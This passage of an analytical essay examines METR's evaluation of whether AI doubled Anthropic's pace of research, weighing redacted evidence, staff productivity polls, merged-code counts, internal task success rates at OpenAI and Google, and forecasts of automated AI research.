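A jump and a faster rate could also have happened together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models, and inferred that they were different versions of those models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than it appears to.

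### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other companies did.

Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* attributes much of the acceleration visible in the public record to this. A company that falls behind and then draws level will appear to accelerate even if the industry's best models improve at a constant rate.

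The size of this effect depends on how far behind Anthropic was. Suppose the industry's best models improve by 15 points a year throughout, and Anthropic starts level with them in March 2024, falls two months behind by October 2025 and catches up over the next year. Its rate of progress then rises from 13.4 points a year to 17.5, which is 1.3 times as fast. Catching up would produce a factor of 1.9 only if Anthropic had been about five months behind. The group that graded *AI 2027* estimated that the leading company was at most about two months ahead of its rivals in 2025, so catching up probably explains part of the increase but not all of it.

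Measures based on released models do not show a doubling in the pace of progress either. Epoch AI's record score has kept rising by about 15 points a year since GPT-5. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would amount to about 17 points a year, while Anthropic's internal index has risen by about 29. The scales may differ somewhat, but the clearest evidence of a faster pace comes from models the public cannot use.

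### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though it called this very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

On METR's central figures, AI alone had not doubled the pace of progress. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times as fast, so AI raised the pace by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the overall factor was 3, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether it had depends partly on whether one counts the whole increase or only AI's share.

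Anthropic's staff disagreed on the causes. One researcher said colleagues had often left ideas untested if the programming would take a day or two, and that AI now let them try many more. Brinsa reports that another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's conclusion about training compute, because money also pays for staff, data and experiments. It can pay for AI agents too, so the explanations based on spending and on AI labour could partly overlap.

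METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends heavily on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi. These expectations make it more notable that most of METR's team settled on a factor of two, but they do not help to separate AI from other causes.

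### Why staff reported a twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

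Individuals can work 12 times as fast while the company as a whole moves only twice as fast. Suppose staff work takes up about 55% of a project's duration, and the rest is spent waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast and the waiting takes as long as before, the whole project takes half as long. Even if AI did the staff work instantly, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast.

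METR had criticised such surveys before. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. That month, in work on its own survey, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, but it still considered surveys a useful addition to other evidence.

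The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who co-wrote METR's original study of time horizons, argued that under several standard economic models this increase implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output.

A simple version of the calculation treats a researcher's output as the geometric mean of code and all other work. If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code counts for a third instead of half, output doubles. The calculation assumes that each new line is as useful and concise as the old ones, but AI can easily write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa acknowledged that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

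### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it, but not what it contained.

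Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood under its safety policy.

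thezvi infers from the cuts that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

METR disclosed several other reasons for caution. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. During the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR added that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

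### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Naam bases his case on records of how often AI succeeded at tasks inside the companies. OpenAI published monthly figures in September and a longer series with a revised method in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for one period with its Gemini Argon model. Naam finds that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the models' tools.

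Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons at 80% success. He got nearly 9 hours, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and about 6 hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes much of the difference to test designers' preference for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

Some of the gap also comes from whose working time sets a task's length. METR uses the times of people new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know their code. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a gap of about threefold or fourfold. When METR compared contractors with its own staff, it found a 5- to 18-fold difference, and an 18-fold difference would leave a gap of only about twofold.

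The gap is also smaller at a lower success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours. METR's November tests put the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours, 20 times as long. Differences in familiarity could explain nearly all of this gap, but only if the largest difference METR found is typical.

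A gap in ability does not mean that growth is slow. Going from 16 minutes to nearly 9 hours means doubling about five times, which would take 18 months at METR's recent pace. Naam's more serious objection is that progress on real work has not kept up with that pace. From June to October, OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

This comparison covers only four months at one company. The tasks may also change as models improve, because researchers have reason to assign harder work once a model can do the easy parts. Two tasks that would each take a person an hour could then differ greatly in difficulty. The success rate could therefore stay level even as the model got better. Naam's data are still better evidence about daily research than a benchmark score, but they don't come from repeated tests on the same tasks.

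Naam and METR therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. The 16 and 9 minutes refer to how much work a model can reliably do alone, while METR's factor of two refers to the growth of ability on well-specified tasks at a different company. Both can be correct if models mostly help people with short pieces of work, which is how Anthropic's staff told METR they used them. The dispute over growth is about whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work, and METR is uncertain about this too. Imas and Garicano's analysis is about the cause, and it could be right whether or not benchmarks exaggerate the models' abilities.

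### Whether each model will speed up the next

METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described early signs that this could change soon. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

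Given these findings, Davidson now thinks the first stage of the loop, from better models to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in useful labour.

He changed his mind less about the second stage, from labour to total effort. Extra labour could not have doubled the pace if shortages of compute for experiments were already severe. That counts against the strictest views on bottlenecks, but compute could still become the limit as labour keeps growing. In the earlier table's terms, the weight of labour could fall from 0.5 towards 0.25. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, so researchers would need larger training runs to find them.

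In the third stage, research effort produces better models. Davidson thinks part of the recent speed-up came from research becoming easier for a time, as when reinforcement learning opened up new gains, so a given amount of effort produced more progress than he had expected. Any part of the acceleration that AI did not cause must have come from this stage or from extra spending, and neither has to grow with each new model.

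Davidson therefore separates two forecasts that people often combine. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because the models are better at research and improving faster. He is only moderately more inclined to believe that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

Others have put dates on the first of these forecasts. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Both assume the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the work AI already does. In METR's November tests, the models failed to design useful evaluations, which suggests that choosing what to study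 could be harder to automate than carrying out the research.
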